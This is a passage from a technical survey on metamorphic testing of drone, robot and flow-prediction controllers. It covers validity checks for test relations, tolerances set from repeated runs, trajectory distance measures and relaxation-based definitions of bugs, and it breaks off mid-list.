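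The second phase targeted this weakness by adding copies of the true markers at different places and angles, and discarding any that fell outside the camera's view. With copies of two markers, 81 of 2,400 tests failed (3.4%), and with copies of all three, 92 of 2,400 failed (3.8%). Both rates are roughly 40 times the earlier 0.09%.

Only unrotated copies caused failures, and the relation may not apply to an exact copy of all three markers. A program that receives only coordinates can't distinguish the load's triangle of markers from an identical one unless it also uses the load's earlier position. The 92 failures point to a real hazard for the crane, but the cause may be the limited information from the camera rather than a bug in the program.

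### Four places to intervene

The crane's testers changed the list of spots the program receives. For a drone, a tester can intervene at any of four points, and the choice affects what the test covers and what can go wrong.

| What the tester changes | Example | What the test covers | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Flip a camera image | Image processing and controller | Shadows or lettering that no longer fit the scene |
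| Estimated state | Flip the sideways position and velocity | Controller only | A velocity or memory left unmirrored |
| Commanded reference | Request a path to the right instead of the left | Controller and plant in closed loop | A command that the plant can't follow |
| Simulated environment | Mirror the obstacles and the wind | The whole simulated system | Starting conditions that don't match |

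Images are the hardest raw sensor data to transform correctly. If a tester moves a landing pad within an image but leaves its shadow behind, the result matches no real scene. Even flipping a whole image can produce an unrealistic input. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell flipped Instagram photos from originals, which it did with 92% accuracy. Some of the clues were visible, such as backward text and shirt buttons on the wrong side. Others were faint traces of the camera's processing and of image compression. With random cropping, which removes the most obvious of these traces, accuracy was still 80%.

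Lin and colleagues express the requirement as an equation. If T is the mirroring and J is everything the camera does to a scene x, a flipped photo is a faithful substitute for a photo of the mirrored scene when

J(T(x)) = T(J(x)).

Common colour processing and compression leave traces in an image, and mirroring the image reverses them. A drone's camera would not produce reversed traces if it recorded the mirrored scene in flight, so a violation they cause is a false alarm.

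Adding objects or changing the weather is harder still. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, only 40.7% of the follow-up scenes made from German driving data and 47.9% of those made from California data passed automatic validity checks, mainly because the image editor often failed to make the requested change. Pass rates were similar for relations written by human experts, at 50.4% and 38.8% respectively, so better relations alone would not have solved the problem.

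Passing these checks did not guarantee a fair test either. Liang and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to judge a sample of 118 valid pairs. The test reported violations in 44% of the pairs, but the drivers considered the car's behaviour reasonable in about a third of those violations. In one, the system added snow and the car kept its speed, which the drivers thought was safe. The drivers agreed with one another only moderately, so that proportion is rough.

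Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, edited images inside a running simulator. The network drove using the edited images, while the simulator calculated the car's motion as usual. To check validity, they compared the shape of the road before and after editing and discarded images in which it had changed too much. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the editing method, and the best method left the road's pixels untouched. The check does not cover friction. Adding snow to an image does not make the simulated road slippery, so the test can't show whether the car would skid.

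**Estimated state.** Changing the numbers that describe the drone's position and motion avoids these problems, but every related number must also change. Suppose a controller tilts the drone 8° towards the target for each metre of distance, and 3° against the direction of motion for each metre per second of speed. With right as positive, a drone 0.5 m to the left of its target and moving right at 1 m/s gets a command of 4 − 3 = +1°. The mirrored drone is 0.5 m to the right and moving left at 1 m/s, so it gets −4 + 3 = −1°. The controller passes because the two commands are equal and opposite.

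If the tester flips the position but not the velocity, the follow-up describes a drone 0.5 m to the right of its target and still moving right, away from it. The controller correctly commands −4 − 3 = −7°. The output map turns this into +7°, and the test reports a 6° mismatch even though the controller has no fault.

The same goes for the controller's memory, such as a running total of past errors, and for the drone's orientation. Zhen and colleagues show that mirroring an orientation described by the rotation matrix O gives ROR. Even a perfect transformation at this level does not test the drone's sensors or state estimation.

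The tester can instead change the commanded reference, which is the path the drone has to follow. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2024) adds, scales and delays such paths for conventional controllers. It warns that large or fast-changing commands easily break the relation without revealing an interesting fault.

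**Simulated environment.** *Gimitest* lets a tester change gravity, wind or the starting state whenever a simulation resets, or alter the observations at each step. When the tester changes the environment, the simulator recalculates all the sensor readings, so they stay consistent with one another. The tester still has to match everything that affects the run.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a network to predict how close a drone would come to obstacles on one simulated mission. The network is a surrogate that helps choose tests for the drone's obstacle-avoidance software, and does not fly the drone. To use it for other missions, they moved and rotated each obstacle layout to line up with the original flight path. If only the relative positions of path and obstacles mattered, the predictions should have been about as accurate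 as before. But the typical error rose from 0.50 m on the original mission to between 0.71 and 1.46 m on three others, so matching the obstacles was not enough. These errors are large, given that the researchers counted any distance below 1.5 m as critical.

Shrinah and colleagues note that a drone's response also depends on its speed, its heading, the controller's internal state and its earlier flight. They attribute the larger errors mainly to missions that cross the obstacle area more than once, since the drone can then meet the same obstacles again. The error was smallest on the mission with a single crossing, which fits this explanation. The errors may also be larger because the network had selected these test cases for their small predicted distances, which tends to favour cases where its predictions are too low.

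### Deciding whether a relation is valid

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, propose a formal check to carry out before scoring. They are the team behind *NOETHER*, but here they treat patterns of that kind only as sources of candidates, which still need checking. A candidate must meet four conditions:

1. It has a basis in physics or in how the software is supposed to work.
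2. The preconditions of the transformation hold.
3. The boundaries of the problem keep their physical meaning after the transformation, and the output can be mapped back correctly.
4. The tolerance is larger than the error of the measuring procedure itself.

The check has four possible outcomes. If the relation meets all four conditions, the tester keeps it as an ordinary test. If conditions 2 and 3 hold only approximately, the tester can use it as a stress test, which shows how the model responds to an unusual input but can't by itself establish a fault. The tester rejects a relation if its physical basis is false or its transformation changes the problem. If evidence is missing, typically for condition 4, the tester defers the decision.

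Condition 4 is the least obvious. Suppose a tester measures a drone's tilt with an instrument accurate to within 0.3°. Two identical tilts could give readings 0.6° apart, so a perfect controller could fail a test with a tolerance of 0.5°. The minimum error depends on the kind of relation. For an exact relation between two computed outputs, it may be only rounding error. If the mirrored points of a mesh don't coincide with the original ones, it includes the error from matching them. When a tester compares whole flights, random differences between runs add to it.

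For each relation they keep, Li and colleagues write a card recording its basis, preconditions, transformation, output map, tolerance and exclusions. Each run then gets one of six verdicts: pass, fail, skip, outside the relation's domain, tolerance problem, or inconclusive. They choose the verdict based on how badly the outputs violate the relation and how far the transformed input is from meeting the relation's conditions. They count a large violation as evidence against the model only if the input meets the conditions closely.

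### Results on flow models

Li and colleagues mainly tested MeshGraphNets, a type of neural network that predicts how a fluid moves. The network receives the velocity at each point of a mesh and predicts the velocities one time step later. In the main case, the fluid is incompressible and flows through a channel past a cylinder. In a second case, compressible air flows around an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. The same check led to different decisions:

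| Relation | Flow past a cylinder | Flow around an airfoil |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the mesh points renumbers the output | Retained | Retained |
| Mirroring the flow mirrors the output | Used as a stress test | Rejected |
| The fluid satisfies incompressible continuity | Deferred | Rejected |

Renumbering the points should change nothing else, and the outputs matched to machine precision in both cases. The network's design guarantees this, so the result mostly confirms that the surrounding software works.

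In the cylinder case, an exact mirror test was not valid because the cylinder was 7.2 mm off centre and some mirrored mesh points were about one mesh spacing away from the nearest original point. The relation failed on all 10 recorded frames when used as a stress test. The median mismatch was 0.737, where 1 would mean a difference as large as the reference field, and was about four times the error from matching mirrored points to original ones.

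The network was otherwise accurate, with a median one-step prediction error of 0.0216, or about 2%, and a mean of 0.044. The mirror mismatch was 34 times the median error and 17 times the mean. Li and colleagues treat this only as an order-of-magnitude gap because mirror mismatch and prediction error measure different things, but it is still good evidence that a low prediction error does not guarantee symmetry.

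The uneven mesh could have contributed to the mismatch, so the researchers also built a perfectly symmetric mesh, where the exact relation was valid. The network failed this test with a mismatch of 1.10. This shows that the network is not exactly symmetric, but the size of the mismatch may not be typical because the channel had no cylinder, unlike the flows in the training data. The researchers then repeated both tests with six trained versions of the network, which varied in random seed or size. These versions failed all 180 stress tests and all 18 exact tests.

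Incompressible continuity means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. Li and colleagues measured this balance with a numerical procedure whose error roughly halves when the mesh spacing halves. On their mesh, even the reference flow had a noticeable measured imbalance. They could not set a meaningful absolute tolerance, so they deferred the relation and instead compared the predicted flow's imbalance with the reference flow's. All 162 comparisons passed, but the threshold allowed the predicted flow's imbalance to be up to 50% larger than the reference flow's. The comparison also requires a reference flow, which may not be available when ground truth is scarce.

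Incompressible continuity was false for the airfoil because the air's density varied by a median factor of 2.25 across the flow, and better measurement would not have helped. The mirror relation failed the check because the air met the airfoil at an angle. Li and colleagues replaced incompressible continuity with the correct law for compressible flow, but had to defer an absolute test of that law too.

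Another experiment gives a rough idea of how many plausible-sounding relations fail the check. Three language models, acting as experts, proposed 25 relations without seeing the conditions. A panel of models then applied the check and kept 4, downgraded 2 to stress tests, rejected 13 and deferred 6. No human experts took part, so the results are weak evidence about what engineers would propose.

### Ten planted faults

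Valid relations are only useful if they find faults. To test this, Li and colleagues planted ten faults in the cylinder-flow software, two of each of five kinds:

| Kind of fault | Fault | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Inflow set to zero | Continuity |
| Boundary | Fluid moving at the wall | Continuity |
| Scaling | Output not converted to physical units | Continuity |
| Scaling | Output doubled | None |
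| Mesh connections | Connections scrambled | Mirror |
| Mesh connections | Connections removed | None |
| Velocity components | Components swapped | Mirror |
| Velocity components | Sideways component set to zero | None |
| Time step | Sign of the update reversed | None |
| Time step | Step doubled | None |

Comparing the imbalance with the reference flow caught three of the ten faults, and mirroring caught two others. Renumbering the points caught none because all ten faults affect the output in the same way under any numbering.

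The network already failed the mirror test before any fault was planted, so the researchers counted a fault as caught only if it increased the mismatch by more than 50%. Removing connections increased the mismatch by 32%, so that fault was not counted as caught. A tester who has only the faulty version can't make this comparison.

Four of the five detections occurred in all six versions of the network. The fifth, in which mirroring detected the scrambled connections, occurred in the four versions of the original size but not in the wider or deeper ones. Multiplying the output by other factors, from 1.1 to 4, never triggered any of the three tests.

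The renumbering test always caught a fault that set the sideways velocity to zero at up to 99% of the mesh points, because the fault selected those points by number. Setting it to zero at every point is a more severe fault, but no test caught it. It satisfied every relation in the set, because zero is its own mirror image and a fault that affects every point doesn't depend on numbering.

### What carries over to controllers

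These networks predict flows rather than choose actions, so the detection results are weak evidence of how many faults the same approach would find in a controller. The four conditions transfer more easily to controllers, but there a relation can also fail for other reasons, such as actuator limits and asymmetric hardware.

Suppose the drone with one weak motor can tilt up to 10° to the right but only 6° to the left. At 1 m from its target, the controller from the earlier example would command 8° to the right on one side but is limited to 6° to the left on the other, so the 2° mismatch is not a fault. Boundaries also matter, as in the channel, so the tester has to mirror any nearby wall or discard the case.

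A good controller accounts for limits in advance. If it can't brake as hard in one direction, it may approach more cautiously from that side long before it reaches the limit. It may therefore not be enough to test only states where no limit or wall comes into play, such as 0.5 m from the target, where the command is 4° on either side.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, analyze how such local asymmetries spread. One of their examples is a robot that must reach a goal near an obstacle. After a quarter turn of the robot and the goal, some of the turned actions still work, but another runs into the obstacle, which did not turn. Let δ be the largest error that assuming perfect symmetry can introduce in a single step of the value calculation. The resulting error in the value of any action, including actions far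 from the obstacle, is then at most

δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is 100δ. This is a worst case, and the actual effect is often much smaller. But it means that checking only the logged state is not enough for a controller, which has to plan for later steps, unlike a model that predicts one step of a flow. As a rough guide, if the drone's controller acts 50 times a second, 100 steps last two seconds, and the tester should at least check for walls and limits that the drone could reach in that time.

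Chang and colleagues also detect asymmetries from data. They train two models to predict the plant's next state, only one of which is constrained to respect the symmetry. Where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the symmetry is probably broken. They use this method to train controllers, but a tester could use it to screen source inputs if the logs cover both sides of the symmetry. It would work best for local asymmetries, such as those caused by an obstacle. A steady breeze affects every state, so no state would stand out, and the tester would still need to measure the wind.

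## Comparing whole runs of a feedback loop

A test on a logged state compares two commands that the drone never carries out. In flight, each command affects the next observation, so a small mismatch may vanish within a second or grow until the drone hits something. To find out which, a tester has to run the source case and the follow-up case from start to finish and compare the runs.

The mirror relation extends to whole runs. Suppose the plant has no randomness. If one run is in state sₖ and the other is in its mirror image gsₖ, a symmetric controller takes the mirrored action in the second run, and a symmetric plant moves to the mirror image of sₖ₊₁. A run that starts from the mirror image of s₀ therefore mirrors the original run at every step. To check this, the tester mirrors the second path back and compares it with the first.

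This relation covers the plant as well as the controller, so a gust at any point during the run can cause a mismatch. The validity check therefore has to apply to the whole run, not just its first state.

### Small differences can shrink or grow

Let dₖ be the distance between the two runs at step k, after mapping the second one back. As a rough model, suppose that at each step the loop multiplies the existing difference by m, and the controller's asymmetry adds a new difference c:

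dₖ₊₁ = m dₖ + c

The difference never exceeds 10c when m = 0.9, but reaches about 2,600c after 100 steps when m = 1.05. A single-action test only measures the mismatch that causes c, and that mismatch could be the same in both cases.

When m is below 1, feedback can make a mismatch harmless. The drone that commands 4° on one side of its target and 2.5° on the other will probably reach the target from both sides, but more slowly from one.

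The opposite can also happen. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained networks on human demonstrations to control simulated robot arms, with noise added to the measured position of the object to be grasped. Human demonstrators steer towards the object, so the arm's own position is a clue to where the object is, and the networks learned to rely on both this clue and the noisy measurement. In one type of network, shifting the measurement by 10 mm in a recorded state changed the action only as much as a 2.5 mm shift would in a network trained without noise. A tester who required small sensor errors to have small effects might pass this network.

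In a full run, however, the arm's position results from the network's earlier actions, so that position is no longer independent evidence, and the arm drifts towards the false position. All 15 networks that met the study's quality checks were more sensitive to a constant offset in full runs than in single actions. Eight followed the false position fully.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured how errors spread in simulated robot-arm tasks. The experiment added a small error to one action and compared the resulting run with an undisturbed one. An error counted as growing if the fitted trend at least doubled it over 24 steps, and as shrinking if the trend at least halved it. When the controller could respond at every step, this feedback often stopped an error from growing but rarely removed it. Errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 of the tested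 states per task, compared with hundreds where they didn't.

The result also depends on the length of the run, so it means little unless that length is given. When recorded actions were replayed without feedback in one lifting task, errors counted as growing in 69.7% of states over 8 steps but in only 21.1% over 24 steps, because most of the growth came early and then levelled off.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for some problems, any smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from recorded demonstrations makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this worst case, and controllers that commit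 to several actions at once can also avoid it.

### When two runs can't stay together

In some loops, even a perfect controller would fail a comparison of long runs, because a tiny difference between two runs grows roughly as e^(λt), where t is the number of steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive and the motion stays bounded, the loop is chaotic.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) changed the starting angle of a simulated walking robot's torso by 0.0005°, and the original and altered runs separated significantly after 50 steps. They tested controllers from three training methods. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, small differences between runs shrank with controllers from two of the methods. On walking and running tasks, differences grew with all three.

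Controllers with similar scores can differ widely in how fast small differences between runs grow. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk and then trained it further to stay close to one good run. The average reward hardly changed, from 920 to 940, but the exponent for this growth fell from 0.19 to 0.003 per step. A difference would grow tenfold in about 12 steps before the further training and in almost 700 steps after it.

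*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. This time is about 5 steps for the original humanoid controller and about 300 for the retrained one. Two runs also stay close for longer if they start closer together. At the original controller's rate, a rounding error of one part in ten million would grow as large as the state itself after about 84 steps. Even if a controller satisfied the mirror relation exactly in theory, its two runs would look unrelated by the end of a 1,000-step test, and the tester would report a fault that doesn't exist.

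For such loops, the tester can either compare just the first few dozen steps or compare a property that doesn't depend on the exact path, such as whether the robot stays upright.

Single-action tests are still useful. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.98 between action error and success rate across 50 trained robot controllers, so controllers with smaller errors nearly always succeeded more often. It still recommends repeated runs, because action error does not reliably rank controllers that are close to each other. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes a case where a network's loss on held-out demonstrations rose while its success in simulation improved. Both papers compare actions with recorded ones rather than with the network's own mirrored actions, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests using single-action tests, which are quick to run,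 to screen many states, and saving whole runs for the suspicious ones.

### Mean distance, Fréchet distance and outcome

Testers need a number for how much two runs differ. The simplest is the mean distance, which compares the two runs at the same moments. For paths a and b with K recorded points each,

d(a, b) = (1/K) Σ ‖aₖ − bₖ‖.

The Fréchet distance ignores timing. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Both can slow down or stop, but neither can go back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both get from start to finish:

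F(a, b) = min over all pacings p, q of [ max over t of ‖a(p(t)) − b(q(t))‖ ]

The third measure is the outcome, such as whether the drone reached its target. The following example shows how much the choice matters. A drone flies 4 m to its target at 1 m/s and then hovers, for a total of 10 seconds. The follow-up run, mapped back, differs in one of three ways:

| Difference | Mean distance | Fréchet distance | Outcome |
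|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 1 s late | 0.40 m | 0 m | Same |
| Swerves 1 m sideways and back within 1 s | 0.05 m | 1 m | Same |
| Stops 0.2 m short | 0.12 m | 0.2 m | Fails if it must stop within 0.1 m |

With a tolerance of 0.15 m, the mean distance flags only the late start, while the Fréchet distance flags the other two. A late start may be harmless for a drone taking photographs but not for one that has to cross a road between cars. Near a wall, the swerve is the most dangerous of the three. All three measures can miss a rapid shake of one or two centimetres, which might wear out the motors. The tester could catch it by comparing the motor commands as well as the paths.

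### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

Two runs from the same input can differ too. Some controllers choose actions partly at random, and real plants have gusts and sensor noise. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), several common simulators also give varying results, for reasons that include physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel.

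The most direct way to set a tolerance is to run the source input several times without changing anything. The distances between these runs show how much mismatch to expect from noise alone, and the tester can set the tolerance at, say, their 95th percentile. For a single measured quantity with normally distributed noise, there is a formula. If the quantity has a standard deviation of σ from run to run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so 95% of differences are below

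ε = 1.96 × √2σ ≈ 2.8σ.

If a drone's final sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the tolerance is about 0.14 m. Averaging four runs of the source and four of the follow-up halves the tolerance to 0.07 m. About one correct pair in 20 will still exceed it, so false alarms add up when there are many follow-ups.

With this method, a more erratic controller gets a larger tolerance and therefore an easier test, so the tester also needs an upper limit on noise based on the task. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) takes this approach for simulated traffic. It defines how much variation is acceptable, then repeats identical tests to study how much the paths of cars and pedestrians vary. If the noise exceeds the limit, the tester should average more runs or record the result as inconclusive. Noise can also differ between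 situations, so a tolerance based on repeated runs in open air may not suit flight next to a wall.

Goyal removed the noise from the controller by giving both runs the same random draws. This works when the two runs are nearly identical, but in a mirror test it works only if the tester can also mirror the effect of each draw.

Outcomes can also vary between identical runs. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) reports running a robot controller twice from each of 128 starting points. The controller succeeded both times from 75 of them, failed both times from 28, and succeeded only once from the other 25. A relation that required both runs to have the same outcome would have failed for about 20% of the starting points, even though nothing had changed. If the tester had kept only the starting points where the first run succeeded,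 about 14% of the second runs would have failed.

### Building new flights from old ones

Mandrioli and colleagues compare whole runs using relations from linear systems theory. Their controllers are classical ones, not learned. Let r be the commanded reference, and let G[r] be the path that the plant actually takes. If controller and plant together form a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time, three relations hold:

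- **Superposition:** G[r₁ + r₂] = G[r₁] + G[r₂]
- **Scaling:** G[αr] = αG[r]
- **Time shift:** shifting r in time by δ shifts G[r] by δ

For example, if a drone climbs 0.2 m in one run and moves 0.2 m sideways in another, superposition predicts its path when it does both at once. Positions are measured from a fixed point, such as where the drone hovers.

A tester can also combine the relations by scaling one reference, delaying another and adding them. Doing the same to the two recorded paths predicts the result. This takes only three runs, one for each original reference and one for the combination. The falsification degree is the mean distance between the predicted and actual paths, which Mandrioli and colleagues also divide by the number of dimensions. A drone that is always 0.45 m from its predicted position in three-dimensional space therefore scores 0.15 m.

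The source references are small and simple so that the linear prediction is reliable for them. For the drone, the source references are 0.2 m in each direction, and the combined references can extend up to 2 m to either side.

To avoid the trivial violations that large, abrupt references cause, the researchers looked for references that the plant follows fairly well, but not in the way that linear theory predicts. They measured how well it follows by the control error, the mean distance between the reference and the actual path, and scored each test by

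fitness = (falsification degree) / b^(c × (control error − limit)),

where b and c are constants that set how harsh the penalty is. With the drone's settings, each additional 0.15 m of control error divides the fitness by about 2.7.

They then used a genetic search. Each candidate is a recipe for combining references, such as "double the first, delay the second by one second and add them". Over 40 generations, the search keeps the recipes with the highest fitness, randomly changes parts of them and swaps parts between them. One search takes about 2,240 runs. For comparison, the researchers also generated 3,200 recipes at random for each of three simulated plants:

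| Plant | Control-error limit | Mean fitness, random | Mean fitness, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 0.15 m | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Engine | 75 rpm | 1.84 | 19.77 |
| Light aircraft | 2 m | 0.17 | 0.71 |

The search did much better than chance on all three. Fitness has no direct physical meaning, but the drone's falsification degree is easier to interpret, and it rose from an average of 0.06 m to 0.14 m. The limit on control error is enforced only through a penalty, and the search's tests sometimes exceeded it. Control error averaged 0.16 m for the drone and about 2.3 m for the aircraft's best tests across ten repeated searches.

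In one test, the drone lost altitude while moving sideways. In another, the engine overshot its predicted speed twice. Its actual speed was closer to the reference than the predicted speed was, so a check of the control error alone would have favoured the faulty-looking behaviour. The aircraft's altitude oscillated slightly, which hardly affected its control error.

Control error explains 40% to 50% of the variation in falsification degree, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63 to 0.71. Mandrioli and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that the two are not correlated among tests within the limit. The rest of the variation is still new information, including cases like the engine's overshoot.

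### The edge of a linear design

A violation of these relations does not necessarily mean that the controller has a fault, as *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2023) explains. Engineers usually design a classical controller using a simplified, linear model of the plant, which is accurate only near a chosen operating point, such as level hover for a drone. Control theory guarantees certain behaviour within what the paper calls the design scope, the range where the model's assumptions hold or where breaking them makes no difference. Outside that range, the controller may still work well, but engineers can only find out by testing it.

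The drone's loss of altitude is an example. When a drone tilts by an angle θ, only a fraction cos θ of its thrust holds it up. At 5° it loses 0.4% of its upward thrust, which a linear model can ignore, but at 20° it loses 6%. The controllers for altitude and sideways movement may each work well alone and still interfere with each other in a fast manoeuvre. The violation shows that the guarantees no longer cover this manoeuvre. Whether losing that much altitude is acceptable depends on what the drone is for.

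Another common cause is that the motors reach full power. Software can't make them push harder, so if the drone has to fly such manoeuvres, it may need a slower reference or stronger motors.

A learned controller usually isn't designed to be linear, and nonlinearity may make it better. For the pendulum with the weak motor, the best command may reverse direction as the lean grows, so a controller that satisfied the scaling relation would perform worse.

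The time-shift relation does not have this problem because it doesn't require linearity. It holds for any loop that starts from the same settled state, as long as neither the task nor the plant depends on absolute time.

Superposition and scaling are still useful for small movements. Near a steady operating point, a smooth loop responds as

G[r] = L[r] + Q[r] + smaller terms,

where the linear part L doubles when r doubles and the quadratic part Q quadruples. The mismatch in a scaling test with α = 2 is then

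G[2r] − 2G[r] ≈ 4Q[r] − 2Q[r] = 2Q[r].

Halving the reference should therefore cut the mismatch to about a quarter, or less if Q is zero. A mismatch that stays the same probably comes from noise. In a superposition test, a mismatch that only halves suggests a kink at the operating point, such as when a drone corrects leftward errors more strongly than rightward ones. The tester can look for this pattern without knowing the linear model, though noise limits how small the movements can be.

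The search itself is harder to transfer to settings where runs are scarce. The drone's tests last 10 seconds each, so 2,240 of them would take more than six hours of real flight. The search also targets violations, so their frequency among its results doesn't measure how often the drone would leave its design scope in normal use.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

The study by Valle and colleagues does involve learned controllers. They tested five networks that move a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction, using two simulated robots and four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, placing it on another and placing it in a container. Each network's test set used five relations:

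| Change to the input | What should happen to the gripper's path | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym | Stays about the same | Language |
| Add an object away from the target | Stays about the same | Irrelevant surroundings |
| Change the brightness | Stays about the same | Appearance |
| Negate the instruction | Changes clearly, or the arm doesn't move | Language |
| Move the target object | Shifts roughly in proportion | Geometry |

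The researchers started from 1,864 source cases in which the network had completed its task. Five follow-ups for each gave 9,320 tests. They compared the paths using the Fréchet distance and also ran the usual check of whether the robot had completed the task. The counts depend heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Failed only the task check | Violated only the relation | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
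| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 1,498 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 3,034 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 4,143 |

The paper prints "8882" instead of 882 in the last row. The task check does not use the tolerance, so its failures add up to 4,295 in every row. Subtracting these from the paper's total of 5,177 failures at the last row's tolerance gives 882.

The overall violation rates of 77%, 48% and 25% are a poor measure of the networks' quality, because the researchers set the tolerances near the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile of the distances from a preliminary analysis. If all five relations set an upper limit on the distance, about 80%, 50% and 20% of tests would exceed such tolerances however good or bad the networks were. The observed rates are close to these figures.

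Comparing the violations with the task check is more informative. At 0.2 m, the robot failed its task in 56% of the tests that violated a relation, compared with 37% of those that didn't. Violations are related to real failures, but only loosely.

Many task failures did not violate a relation because a failed run can follow almost the same path as a successful one, as when a gripper closes 2 cm from an apple. A robot can also violate a relation by taking a strange route and still complete the task. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures, half from each kind of test. The task check mostly caught unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, while the relations also exposed collisions, unsteady movements and inefficient paths. Valle and colleagues describe violations as potential faults, so the 1,991 cases that only the relations flagged are unconfirmed.

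Using only successful source cases prevents the relations from getting credit for failures that were already there. But selecting these cases required a working task check, which a tester without ground truth may not have. The selection also makes the follow-ups look worse by comparison, because some of the source runs will have succeeded by luck. In the earlier experiment with 128 starting points, about 14% of runs failed after an initial success with no change to the input. The rate for these five networks could be higher or lower.

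Repeating the source runs would have settled this and provided a tolerance based on noise. The reported total of more than 11,000 runs matches one run for each source case and each follow-up. Repeating every source case once would have added about a sixth to the 61 hours of computing time.

Some of the relations are also questionable. At the loosest tolerance, adding an object caused the most violations for 14 of the 20 combinations of network and task. The researchers describe the added object as far from the target, but they placed it only 0.1 m away. A robot might reasonably take a wider path around it, in which case the relation would not apply.

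Negating the instruction should change the path by at least the tolerance, so raising the tolerance from 0.1 m to 0.2 m makes this relation stricter. Yet the paper reports that violations of all five relations fell, which only makes sense if the researchers reversed the tolerances for this one.

Only the relation about moving the target uses the geometry of the scene to predict how the path should change. The paper gives no values for α and β, the lower and upper bounds on how far the path may shift per metre of target movement, but α can be worked out from geometry. The Fréchet distance between two paths is at least the distance between their endpoints, because it always matches the end of one path to the end of the other. If the target moves 0.2 m and the gripper reaches it in both runs, the Fréchet distance must be at least 0.2 m. For two straight paths from the same start, it is exactly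 0.2 m. A tester could therefore set α slightly below 1, to allow for small differences in grip, without looking at any of the networks' results.

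## Using easier and harder versions of the same situation

The outcome of a run is easy to check, but a crash does not always mean that the controller made a mistake. Suppose a 1 kg drone is falling at 6 m/s when its controller takes over. With g = 10 m/s² and a maximum thrust of 20 N, it can slow down by at most 10 m/s per second, so it needs 6²/(2 × 10) = 1.8 m to stop. If it starts 1 m above the ground, it will crash whatever the controller does, but a better controller could have prevented a crash from 3 m.

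Most situations have no such simple formula. To find out whether a crash was avoidable, a tester would need to know what the best possible controller would have done, which is the missing ground truth. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the situation with a harder one. If the controller saves the drone from a height of 2 m but crashes from 2.5 m at the same speed, the crash was avoidable, because the controller could have flown as if the ground were half a metre higher. The tester can conclude this without knowing the drone's mass or thrust.

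### What "easier" has to mean

Let P(π, s) be the probability that controller π fails from situation s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability any controller can achieve from s. Eniser and colleagues call s a bug in π if P(π, s) > P*(s). A situation in which every controller crashes can't be a bug, because both probabilities are 1.

They also define a version for single runs. Simulators usually generate gusts and noise with a random number generator. Fixing the generator's starting value, called the random seed, makes a run repeatable. A run is a seed-bug if it fails but another controller would have succeeded from the same situation with the same seed.

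A seed-bug is not always a bug. Suppose a drone can fly home by a sheltered route, where 1% of flights fail, or by an exposed one, where 50% fail. The best controller takes the sheltered route. If a flight on that route fails but the exposed route would have worked with the same gusts, the run is a seed-bug even though the controller made the right choice. Without randomness, the definitions of bug and seed-bug agree.

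Situation t relaxes situation s, meaning that it is at least as easy, if for every controller π_s there is a controller π_t that succeeds from t on every seed where π_s succeeds from s. The same π_t has to be used for every seed, so it can't rely on knowing the gusts in advance.

Now suppose that t relaxes s, but π fails more often from t than from s. The best controller for s fails with probability P*(s). By the definition, some controller does at least as well from t, so P*(t) ≤ P*(s). Therefore

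P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t),

and t is a bug in π. The proof for seed-bugs is even shorter. If π succeeds from s but fails from t with the same seed, the definition guarantees that another controller succeeds from t.

This relation compares outcomes, so the controller can choose different actions in the two situations without violating it. This matters when several actions are equally good. However, the relation can't detect a controller that fails in both situations.

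### Searching for bugs

The full version of the study is in a doctoral thesis, Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*. Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of partly random inputs. The program in the thesis, π-fuzz, starts by building a pool of varied situations:

1. Pick a state from the pool (80% of the time) or a new random starting state (20%).
2. Take a random number of steps from it, up to 3 in a driving game and up to 25 in two others. In a fifth of these walks, draw the actions from the controller's own probabilities, since purely random actions often lead to hopeless states.
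3. Add the resulting state to the pool only if it differs enough from every state already there.

An oracle then examines each state in the pool. Enişer describes three:

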